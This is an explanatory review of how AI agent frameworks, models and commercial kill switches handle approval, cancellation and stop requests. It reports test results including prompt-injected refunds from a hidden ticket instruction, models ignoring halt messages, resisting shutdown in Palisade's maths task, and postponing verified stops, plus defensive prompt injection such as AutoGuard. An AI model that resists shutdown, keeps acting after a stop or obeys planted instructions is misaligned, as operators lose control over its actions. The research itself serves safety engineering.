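| Framework and version | Sibling acts during an approval pause | Resuming repeats an action | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Only with blocking tools | Yes |
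| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Only with blocking tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Only with blocking tools | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but see below |

All five frameworks that could require approval before an action had the sibling leak. They also violated the guarantee about rejected actions, because the sibling had already run before a person could reject it. CrewAI collected human feedback only after a tool had run, so it had no approval step to test.

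Resuming repeated actions in both versions of LangGraph because they restart the paused step from its beginning. If the step pays the $40 refund for the kettle and then asks a manager to approve a goodwill voucher, the customer gets a second $40 when the manager answers. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed because they keep a record of completed work. At least in LlamaIndex, this protects only finished steps. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a step that was partway through when the program saved its state runs again from the beginning.

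Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. An asynchronous tool regularly returns control to the framework, which can then cancel it. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes, so Python frameworks usually run it on a separate thread, which they cannot safely interrupt. The framework can report the run as cancelled while the thread goes on to issue a refund. Replacing an asynchronous payment library with a blocking one could therefore make the Cancel button less effective. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools finished their work after a cancellation.

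The timeout results need more caution. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. Their failures therefore reflect a common workaround rather than a built-in control. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect, which technically keeps the fourth promise but makes the caller wait past the deadline and doesn't prevent the action. OpenAI's SDK took the safest approach by not allowing a time limit on a blocking tool.

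Temporal, a system that records every step of a workflow so that it can recover from crashes, avoided only some of these problems in Khan's tests. It didn't repeat finished work after a restart, but a sibling branch still acted during an approval pause, and blocking work continued after cancellation unless it regularly reported back to Temporal. Khan doesn't count the sibling result as a breach of Temporal's documented guarantees, because the documentation doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

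### How often models trigger the leak

The sibling leak can occur only when a plan has at least two calls in the same step. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model, looking for turns in which the model requested both a consequential action and a harmless look-up. Three of the models never or almost never did this when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They didn't combine calls there even when every call was harmless, so Khan tested them again through other providers, using newer versions of two.

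For the live runs, Khan took the three tasks most likely to cause a leak and connected the models' plans to a real LangGraph workflow.

| Model | Risky plan in ten tasks | Leaks in live runs of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (V4-flash for the ten tasks, deepseek-chat for the live runs) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

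The 1,200 live runs produced 215 leaks in total, and every risky plan led to a leak. GPT-4o also leaked in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js, again whenever it produced a risky plan.

The 215 leaks show that a model's plan can trigger the fault when the approval request is on one branch and the consequential action is on another, as Khan arranged them in the live workflow. They don't measure how many harmful actions escape approval in ordinary use. If the shop attached the approval to the refund itself, the only calls running alongside it in these plans would be look-ups, which change nothing.

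The more dangerous plan contains two consequential calls, like the refund and the email. GPT-4o produced such a plan in all 500 runs of five tasks that Khan chose because they needed two such actions, for example deleting something and then deploying software. Such plans were much less common on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that Khan did not write. GPT-4o combined consequential calls in nine of the 52 turns where it made any, and Claude never did. Neither model combined a consequential call with a harmless look-up in any of the 71 turns that included a consequential call. They usually looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

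That habit offers some protection, but the framework doesn't enforce it, and 39% of the retail tasks and 30% of the airline tasks give a model the opportunity to break it because they require at least two consequential actions. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often. The shop could check its own agent's logs and count the turns that combine calls.

An attacker can also encourage a model to make such a plan. Khan gave four models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and ran each model 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund together with look-ups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the workflow was waiting for approval. As before, the approval request was on a separate branch, but this time the action was the kind that the shop would want a manager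 to stop.

### Public reports of the same faults

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents reported by other people, all from LangGraph, LangGraph.js or LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work after a resume, and two involved work that continued after a cancellation. The other five involved parallel approval requests, such as a step that ran again after a person had answered only one of its two pending requests.

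None of the 13 reports describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Users might not notice this fault, or might blame the tool, but the simpler explanation is that it is rare. The reports are better evidence for the resume and cancellation faults, which users encountered without looking for them. We can't estimate from the reports how often any fault occurs, because nobody knows how many runs had no fault.

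Khan reported another fault directly to LangGraph's developers. For high durability, LangChain recommends a "sync" setting, which is supposed to make LangGraph save its progress before each new step. Khan found that LangGraph saves a step's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. If the program crashes at the wrong moment, one computer may repeat the step and its effects while another recovers correctly. Several developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would fix the order.

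### Maintainers' responses and later releases

By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had partly fixed the problem with multiple approval requests and closed three related bugs. A maintainer's request for a general solution was still open.

LangGraph treats the underlying behaviour as intended. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, gui asked how a safety check could stop an agent running alongside it. A respondent said that the approval function only pauses execution and never cancels a parallel branch. Raising an error in the safety check does cancel the other branch, but the agent may already have sent something by the time the check finishes, and Khan's results suggest that a blocking tool would keep running after the cancellation. The respondent recommended running the check first if any leakage is unacceptable.

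Developers also have to work around the repeats. One explains in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that their team would have to split steps in two just to make some code run once. LangChain similarly advises developers to put actions after the approval request or in separate steps, and to make anything before the request safe to repeat. This advice appears in documentation that covers features from version 1.2.12, several releases after the one Khan tested. Following it would prevent the repeats and many sibling leaks, but LangChain still says on the same page that the function pauses the graph, and doesn't warn that a parallel branch can act in the meantime.

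*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviews the controls in later releases. In LangGraph 1.2.16, a tool call may already have started when an operator cancels the run. OpenAI's SDK 0.24.0 still can't stop a blocking tool. CrewAI 1.15.28 lets developers run a check before each tool call, but some errors in that check let the call go ahead, and human review still comes after the action. Zhan and colleagues worked from documentation and released code and did not repeat Khan's tests, so they may have missed changes to the sibling leak. They found that every pre-action check runs inside the framework's own process rather than at the service or device that carries out the action.

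### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action before a tool performs it. The developer puts a wrapper of about 22 lines of Python around the tools. The wrapper sends the gate the run's identifier, a name for the action and whether it needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
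2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still start the refund and the email at the same time, or leave a thread running after a cancellation, but the gate now makes those calls wait or refuses them. Look-ups can continue because they don't go through the gate.

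Under the fourth rule, the gate holds the email only if the shop has marked emails as needing approval. Otherwise it releases the email at once, as the framework would have done. The gate makes an approval rule reliable, but someone still has to choose which actions the rule covers.

The duplicate rule also needs a stable name for each action, such as "refund" plus the order number. If the wrapper generates a new name for every attempt, the gate can't detect repeats. If two different refunds share a name, the gate refuses the second, which would lead to customer complaints but not a double payment.

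With the gate in place, Khan's tests of all six frameworks no longer produced the failures, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In 20 τ-bench conversations where the gate approved every action immediately, all 20 consequential actions went through, but that is too few to show that the gate rarely refuses legitimate actions. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds, in conversations that took over half a minute each. When the gate saves each decision to disk first, so that decisions survive a crash, the typical delay in Khan's load tests was about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

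### What the proof covers and what can bypass the gate

Khan's checks of the gate's decision rules were unusually thorough. Khan used one tool to prove that the rules hold in a simplified model that handles requests one at a time. A search of about 75 million states of a model with simultaneous requests, using a second tool, found no violation, and Khan used a third to extend the result to any number of runs and actions. Khan then compared the model with the real program across 12 million random operations and found no differences. The work exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

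The proof covers the model's rules, not the operating system, the network code or the wrappers. It also assumes that every action goes through the gate, so it doesn't cover any tool the shop forgot to wrap.

Khan's solution has the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate. A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error on first use, so the shop finds out before any money moves. All five Python frameworks worked with the gate under this restriction, but the tests used harmless stand-ins for real actions. A real refund tool under the same restriction couldn't reach the payment service either, so something on the gate's side would have to send the approved refund. The restriction also works only on Linux and covers only network traffic, so tools that act through shared files need further limits.

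The gate fails closed, so an outage would stop all the shop's refunds. Khan also tested a version with three linked copies of the gate. When the leading copy crashed, another took over within two seconds and still refused an action that the first had already released. The gate doesn't protect against someone taking over the manager's account, because an approval from that account looks genuine.

### Intercepting calls inside the SDK

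*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) checks tool calls at an earlier point. The system, which is unrelated to the AEGIS for supercomputers, modifies the SDK at runtime and supports 14 frameworks. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the modified SDK sends the call to a separate server before anything runs. The server searches the call for 22 suspicious patterns, such as commands that delete database tables, and applies the customer's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

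While a call is pending, no tools run and the model receives no further requests, so the email should wait along with the refund. Pausing the whole agent looks like a simpler fix for the sibling leak than marking every action, although it also delays harmless look-ups. Yuan and colleagues tested attacks, false alarms and speed, but not parallel calls during a pause.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers compiled from known techniques. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all six of them database queries containing "or" conditions, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Because AEGIS looks for known patterns, these results are weak evidence that it would block new attacks. Unless a shop wrote its own rule for refunds, AEGIS would also miss a wrongful $40 refund, because the call contains the same text as a correct one.

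AEGIS checks what a call contains, while SoundGate tracks whether somebody has approved, rejected or cancelled the call and whether it has already happened. A shop could use both, since a suspicious call may need blocking even if nobody has pressed Stop, and a refund that looks normal may be a repeat.

AEGIS is easier to bypass because it can't intercept calls made outside the SDK. Like an SDK's self-check, it fails against an attacker who can alter the SDK. AEGIS makes its changes in memory, so a hash of the SDK's files can't show whether the interception is active. The shop would need to check separately that calls still reach the AEGIS server, for example by sending a test call that AEGIS should block.

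A framework can also hold tool calls itself until they are approved. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that runs tool calls in batches, but only after they pass permission checks and any confirmation. If it finishes all the confirmations before starting a batch, the refund and the email would both wait for the manager, and the look-ups could still run in parallel afterwards. Cancellation is harder, because *Agentao* can pass a cancellation only to tools that support it.

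## Experiments in asking a running model to stop

Khan's gate works whether or not the model cooperates. Asking the model to stop is easier, because it takes only a line of text, and people who don't run the agent can do it too. In recent experiments, models obeyed between none and all of these requests, depending on the model, the wording, the timing and whether the model could check who had sent the request.

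### Turning an agent away at the start

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) introduces the Recuse Signal, a line of text that a server adds to its ordinary output to ask automated agents to withdraw. It resembles robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Neither blocks access, so an agent with valid credentials can ignore the signal and continue.

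In the largest test, five models had the harmless task of connecting to a server and reporting how full its disk was. The connection worked, but the server displayed a banner that labeled it a production system and prohibited access by AI agents. Each model made 20 attempts.

| Model | Withdrew without running a command |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
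| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |

These four models withdrew in 66 of 80 attempts. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the banner in only three attempts and withdrew in none of them, so Munirathinam left it out of the total. Without the banner, the five models completed the job in 98 of 100 attempts, which is good evidence that the banner caused the withdrawals.

None of the models withdrew in the 176 attempts where they saw a milder notice, which either asked them to slow down or simply warned them. They didn't measurably slow down either, and in 100 attempts with the warning, no model mentioned it to the operator.

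A server's notice can also conflict with what the operator has said. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, but in only one of five when its system prompt said that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still withdrew every time, although Claude Code had only two runs. GPT-4o was arguably right to continue if the authorisation was genuine, but an attacker who could edit the prompt could write the same sentence.

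### Asking it to stop halfway

Stopping an agent in the middle of a job was harder. An agent running on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a message that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no more commands. This message came at the end of the command's output, where a real server could put it, in half of the runs, and as a separate message in the conversation in the other half.

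| Where the halt message appeared | Runs | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| In the conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly what remained of the job. Moving the message into the conversation made the agents notice it, but they typically finished the work before reporting that somebody had asked them to stop.

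Munirathinam acknowledges that some of these agents may have been finishing up rather than ignoring the order, since only a few harmless commands remained. A refund agent that did the same would pay the refunds it had already planned.

On the same job, with the message in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. With so few runs, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Both models are also well behind current ones. The gap between them in identical conditions is more useful than either rate, because it means an operator can't assume that a stop request will work on an untested model.

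### A harness that ends the loop itself

Munirathinam also built a harness that searches every tool result for the halt line and, if it finds the line, ends the loop before sending anything more to the model. On a simulated task run 20 times with each of six models, the harness stopped all 120 runs. When the models decided whether to stop, they did so in only 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

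The perfect score follows from the design. The model gets no further turn after the halt line arrives, so it can't choose another action. Any other model would give the same result as long as the code worked. The 120 runs therefore confirm that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools. Another 60 runs without a halt line showed no false stops. Only the result of 28 out of 120 measures how the models behave.

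Like any stop in the harness, this one doesn't recall queued jobs or reach agents running elsewhere. The halt line is also ordinary text, so outsiders could use it to stop the agent. If the harness accepted the line from any tool result, a customer could halt the shop's refunds by pasting it into a support ticket. The shop would have to accept the line only from a trusted source or require a signature.

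### Website text that tries to stop a stranger's agent

When a stranger's agent is harvesting email addresses from a shop's website, the shop controls only the text that the agent reads there, not the agent's harness. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether such text can halt an agent during a harmful task. Lee, Kim and Park first posted the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it.

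The KillBench benchmark contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data. Each request uses a known trick for getting past a model's refusals. The researchers put the stopping text on the second web page the agent visits, then watch what it does.

The halt rate counts only agents that stop as soon as they read the text, before doing any harm. Agents that had already refused the task on their own are excluded from the total. Suppose that of 100 agents given harmful requests, 20 refuse before reaching the text, 40 stop when they read it, 10 stop after doing part of the task, and 30 finish. The halt rate is 40 out of the 80 that reached the text, or 50%.

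Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text. They also ran 250 legitimate tasks to see how often the same text stopped honest agents.

| Text on the page | Mean halt rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against a small model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

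AutoGuard tries candidate texts on several models and keeps the one that works best. It looks for text that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, rather than text that orders the model to stop. This probably explains why its text made fewer honest agents fail than the handwritten order did, though most of them still failed.

AutoGuard's results varied widely around the mean. Its best result was 98.1%, against an agent that ran on Grok 4.3 and could also see images. When the agent's system prompt told it to ignore stopping text in web pages, AutoGuard's rate averaged 16.4%. Anyone who deliberately runs a malicious agent could add that instruction, so 16.4% is the better guide to how well the text would work against a prepared attacker.

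AutoGuard may disrupt too many legitimate agents to be practical for most websites. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and ten of them are malicious. At the rates Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would stop about five of the ten before they did any harm, but it would also make about 560 legitimate agents fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. The researchers suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms or account settings, which would reduce these failures. They ran the legitimate tasks only on GPT-5.2 and tested each combination once, so the exact figures could change.

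KillBench also assumes that the agent reads the text. Some agents look only at a picture of the page, drop long passages from their input, or never open the page. If half of the malicious agents missed the text, a 47.1% halt rate would fall to about 24%.

The method is a defensive use of prompt injection, so it conflicts with developers' efforts to make models ignore instructions hidden in web pages. Each success in those efforts would make website text less effective as a kill switch.

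### Models that resisted a shutdown

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Perez reports more than 100,000 runs in total.

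*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives shutdown resistance rates for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

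Perez also reports that most models resisted more when the same instruction was in the system prompt, with resistance as high as 97% for models explicitly told to allow shutdown. Developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt, so they might well put a stop rule where it is less effective.

### Conflicting instructions as the explanation

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed the models' behaviour to conflicting instructions, since shutting down would prevent them from finishing the maths task. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times.

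| What the instructions said | Gemini allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the task | 7% |
| Finish the task, but allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediately going ahead as a failure, including attempts to hand in the finished answers early, so Gemini's 7% does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

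These results are strong evidence against a drive to survive in this test. If the models had valued their survival, the threat of replacement should have made them resist more. Zero failures in 1,000 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind also doesn't claim that the same wording would work everywhere.

A small replication found the same pattern. In a one-week project for BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction in the system prompt. With wording based on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. Palisade's own figure for o4-mini was 23.4%.

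A Palisade researcher replied that the team had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. The two teams still disagree about how far clearer wording solves the problem. Palisade found that giving shutdown absolute priority did not eliminate resistance in every model. The researcher also argued that some prompt will remove almost any single behaviour, so finding one does little to help predict when the behaviour will return. The researcher said Palisade came across the resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried.

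The discussion under Google DeepMind's post was about what to expect from more capable models. One commenter argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any task. Developers can forbid individual behaviours, but they can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that the results can be explained just by the model following its instructions and understanding that this shutdown would prevent this task. They provide little evidence about whether training has given models a general habit of protecting themselves.

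A refund agent that keeps paying costs the shop the same amount whether its goal is to clear the queue or to survive, but the reason affects the remedy. If the cause is a conflict between instructions, the shop should write down which one comes first and test that wording on the model it uses.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risks from the Palisade results, because the task was harmless and the evidence came from one study of one task. Thorstad also blames the problem largely on Grok 4, but o4-mini also resisted despite an instruction to allow shutdown, which weakens that point. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resistance to shutdown was 15.8%, one of the lowest among the kinds of misbehaviour tested.

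### Signed stop requests and newer models

Another problem for a model told to stop is that the order might be fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models a way to check. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a stop request and had the model respond as though it were in the middle of the job. Each request carried a digital signature, which the model could ask the harness to verify before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse.

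The researchers ran 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks from each of three sources, six wordings and ten cut-off points. Refusing, postponing the stop or continuing the task counted as a failure. The models failed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions, and 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks).

Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on Terminal-Bench 2 without signatures. In a third test, they planted an emergency stop order in files and database results that the agent had to read. A genuine operator would be unlikely to put a stop order there, so stopping was a mistake.

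| Model | Failed to stop for a signed request | Failed to stop for an unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

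Signatures helped with Anthropic's Fable 5, which obeyed every signed stop request but carried on after almost a quarter of the unsigned ones. It stopped for only one planted order. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped whoever was asking, so a customer could halt it by writing "emergency halt" in a support ticket.

An agent that obeys too readily can cause more harm than interrupted work. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

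The model didn't always stop after a signature was confirmed. In the tests based on developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. In another test, a message told the agent that 95% of the token budget was gone and that it should stop. Kimi treated the message as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

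The wording of a stop order needs care. A plain "Stop now, please" had the highest failure rate in the developers' sessions, at 2.7%, while the budget warning had the highest on SWE-bench. Cancelling the task, with a statement that nobody would use the changes, had the lowest rate in all three settings. Removing the reason to finish may work better than only demanding a stop, although the study didn't test that explanation separately.

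These rates are more relevant to current agents than those for GPT-4o, but they measure only the model's next response. The harness blocked every command, and no process shut down. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models rated how likely each conversation was to be an evaluation, and their scores averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench, about 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would pass every test.

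### Changes from one release to the next

A model can behave very differently from its predecessor. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a game of up to 15 turns. A model could take a marshmallow on any turn and then receive one for each turn left, or wait until the end and receive three in total. The user told the model to wait, so it could get more than three only by disobeying.

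Claude Opus 4.6 waited in one of 20 games, while its successor, Opus 4.7, waited in all 20. In 11 of the 19 games where Opus 4.6 didn't wait, its output described the instruction as a test or an attempt to manipulate it. The game involved no tools and nothing of value, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would keep issuing refunds after being told to stop. But such a large change between two releases is a good reason for the shop to repeat its own stop tests whenever it changes models.

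Bühler and colleagues also reversed the game, so that waiting earned the larger reward and the user told the model to take the marshmallow at once. Seven of the twelve models mostly followed the user in both versions. Only Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always obeyed the instruction to wait but always refused to take the marshmallow at once in the reversed game. The shop would want roughly this behavior from an agent that should stop on request but shouldn't pay every refund a customer demands.

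Sometimes an agent should stop without being asked, for example when an earlier step has failed and the rest of the job no longer makes sense. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 23% of such cases. When it was told that a justified stop counted as completing the task, this rose to 79%. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents tested still stopped correctly less than half the time.

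### When an agent has reason to allow a shutdown

The experiments measure whether models allow a stop, but not whether they have a good reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies that question mathematically. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows *U*.

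Acting at once has an expected value of *E[U]*. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational person will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting has an expected value of *E[max(U, 0)]*. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

*Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's estimate allows for both a good and a bad outcome, because the person's decision then gives the robot useful information.

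Suppose the refund agent estimates a 60% chance that a refund will gain the shop $10 and a 40% chance that it will lose the shop $10. Paying at once has an expected value of $2. Waiting for a manager who always decides correctly has an expected value of $6, because the manager will stop the bad refunds. Waiting is worth $4 more. If the agent put the chance of a good refund at 100%, the expected value would be $10 either way, and waiting would add nothing.

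The result changes when the manager can make mistakes. If the manager is wrong one time in ten, the uncertain agent still does better by waiting, with an expected value of $5. But an agent that is 95% sure expects $9 from paying at once and only $8.50 from waiting, so it would do better to bypass the manager. In this example, waiting is better only if the manager makes fewer mistakes than the agent would make alone.

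Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when people make fewer mistakes on decisions with more at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong reason to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

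The argument depends on the agent having the same goal as the person, being uncertain what that goal is, and treating an order to stop as evidence that it has made a mistake. An agent with a fixed goal may instead have an incentive to resist being stopped. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under certain assumptions about how they choose, agents that prefer the outcome of staying on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Language models have no stated goal that would show which description fits them, so neither result predicts what a particular model will do.

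The robot in the game can also identify who is pressing the switch. Biyani and colleagues' models often couldn't, and in many of their failures on Terminal-Bench 2 they said the request looked suspicious. Doubt about the sender gives a model a reason to ignore an order to stop, unlike the robot's doubt about its goal, which gives it a reason to accept one.

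## What commercial kill switches do and who can trigger them

A company that doesn't want to rely on a model to obey a stop order can buy a control that an administrator operates. Suppliers' manuals are good evidence of what such a control is supposed to switch off, but poor evidence of how well it works on a misbehaving agent. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the five products below on agents.

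### What each product cuts off

Two of the products act on the agent's identity so that it can't get new tokens. In June 2026, Okta, which sells login services to companies, described the kill switch in Okta for AI Agents as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. Tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them, so a complete stop takes four actions.

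Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable a single agent's identity or a blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates agents. A policy can also block tokens for every agent identity in the tenant, which is one customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud.

Two other products block access at the gateway through which a company's agents reach their models. CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* advertises a switch that cuts off access to chosen models and model providers. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, blocks one agent at its gateways, called model proxies. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* calls this quarantine.

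The fifth product, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (August 2026), lets a company revoke one type of credential, such as personal access tokens, and leave the others active. Previously, the emergency control revoked all of a user's credentials together. The product wasn't designed specifically for agents, but coding agents often work with a developer's credentials.

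| Product | What it cuts off | Who can trigger it | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | New tokens for one agent | Administrator | No, but planned |
| Microsoft agent identity controls | New tokens for one agent, a blueprint's agents or all agents | Administrator, or the agent's sponsor for one agent | Only for some conditions |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Access to chosen models through a gateway | Authorised administrator | No |
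| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | One agent's access to protected model proxies | User with the required permissions | No |
| GitHub revocation by type | One type of credential, for one user or many | Enterprise owner, organisation administrator or member with a special permission | None described, but software can send the command |

The suppliers have much less to say about speed. None of them gives a measured time from the order to the agent's last action.

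| Product | Stated speed | What can continue | How service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | None | Work using tokens already issued | Not described |
| Microsoft | None for agents | Agents using a person's identity, and possibly tokens already issued | An owner or administrator enables the agent again |
| CrowdStrike | "Rapidly" | The agent's program and any tools it has started | A person restores access |
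| MuleSoft | "Instantly" | Tools already running, and access through unprotected proxies | A user selects "Restore Model Access" |
| GitHub | None | Work using other types of credential | Not described, but users must replace deleted credentials |

For the refund agent, the two model switches would prevent new decisions but wouldn't cancel a refund that a tool was already sending. The two identity switches could prevent that refund only if the payment service still had to request a new token. The shop would therefore need to know which switch it had bought before relying on it.

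### When the announcement promises more than the manual

In September 2026, a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. The company launched one on 3 November. In the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), CrowdStrike promised that a defender could terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from relaunching and cut off its network access.

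Only the block on model access was available at launch, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike said termination on the machine would come soon but gave no date. CrowdStrike (2026) described the release more modestly on its blog, as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

In late November, the product page still listed stopping agents by type as "coming soon". A customer might therefore have to cut off a model for every agent that reaches it through the gateway, although EconoTimes says the control acts on a single agent's connection. The shop should ask for a demonstration with two agents on the same model.

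MuleSoft also claims more in its launch post than in its manual. In the post, it says that quarantine blocks an agent at every model proxy simultaneously and that other agents will refuse its requests. According to the manual, quarantine blocks the agent only at proxies where the customer has applied the Agent Kill Switch policy. Customers have to repeat the set-up for each proxy, so the agent would not be blocked at any proxy they forgot. The feature also works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

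The launch post says a stop can apply to a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant, but the manual explains only how to quarantine an agent. It also says that "Restore" returns an agent to its exact state before the stop "without manual data repair". The restored state can't include changes outside the agent, such as a refund it paid but didn't record.

Operators can also make mistakes during set-up. MuleSoft's detection policy and its kill-switch policy each read the agent's name from a field in its token, and both must use the same field. Otherwise, the switch won't block the name that the detector flags. A detection policy with no rules forwards every request and detects nothing.

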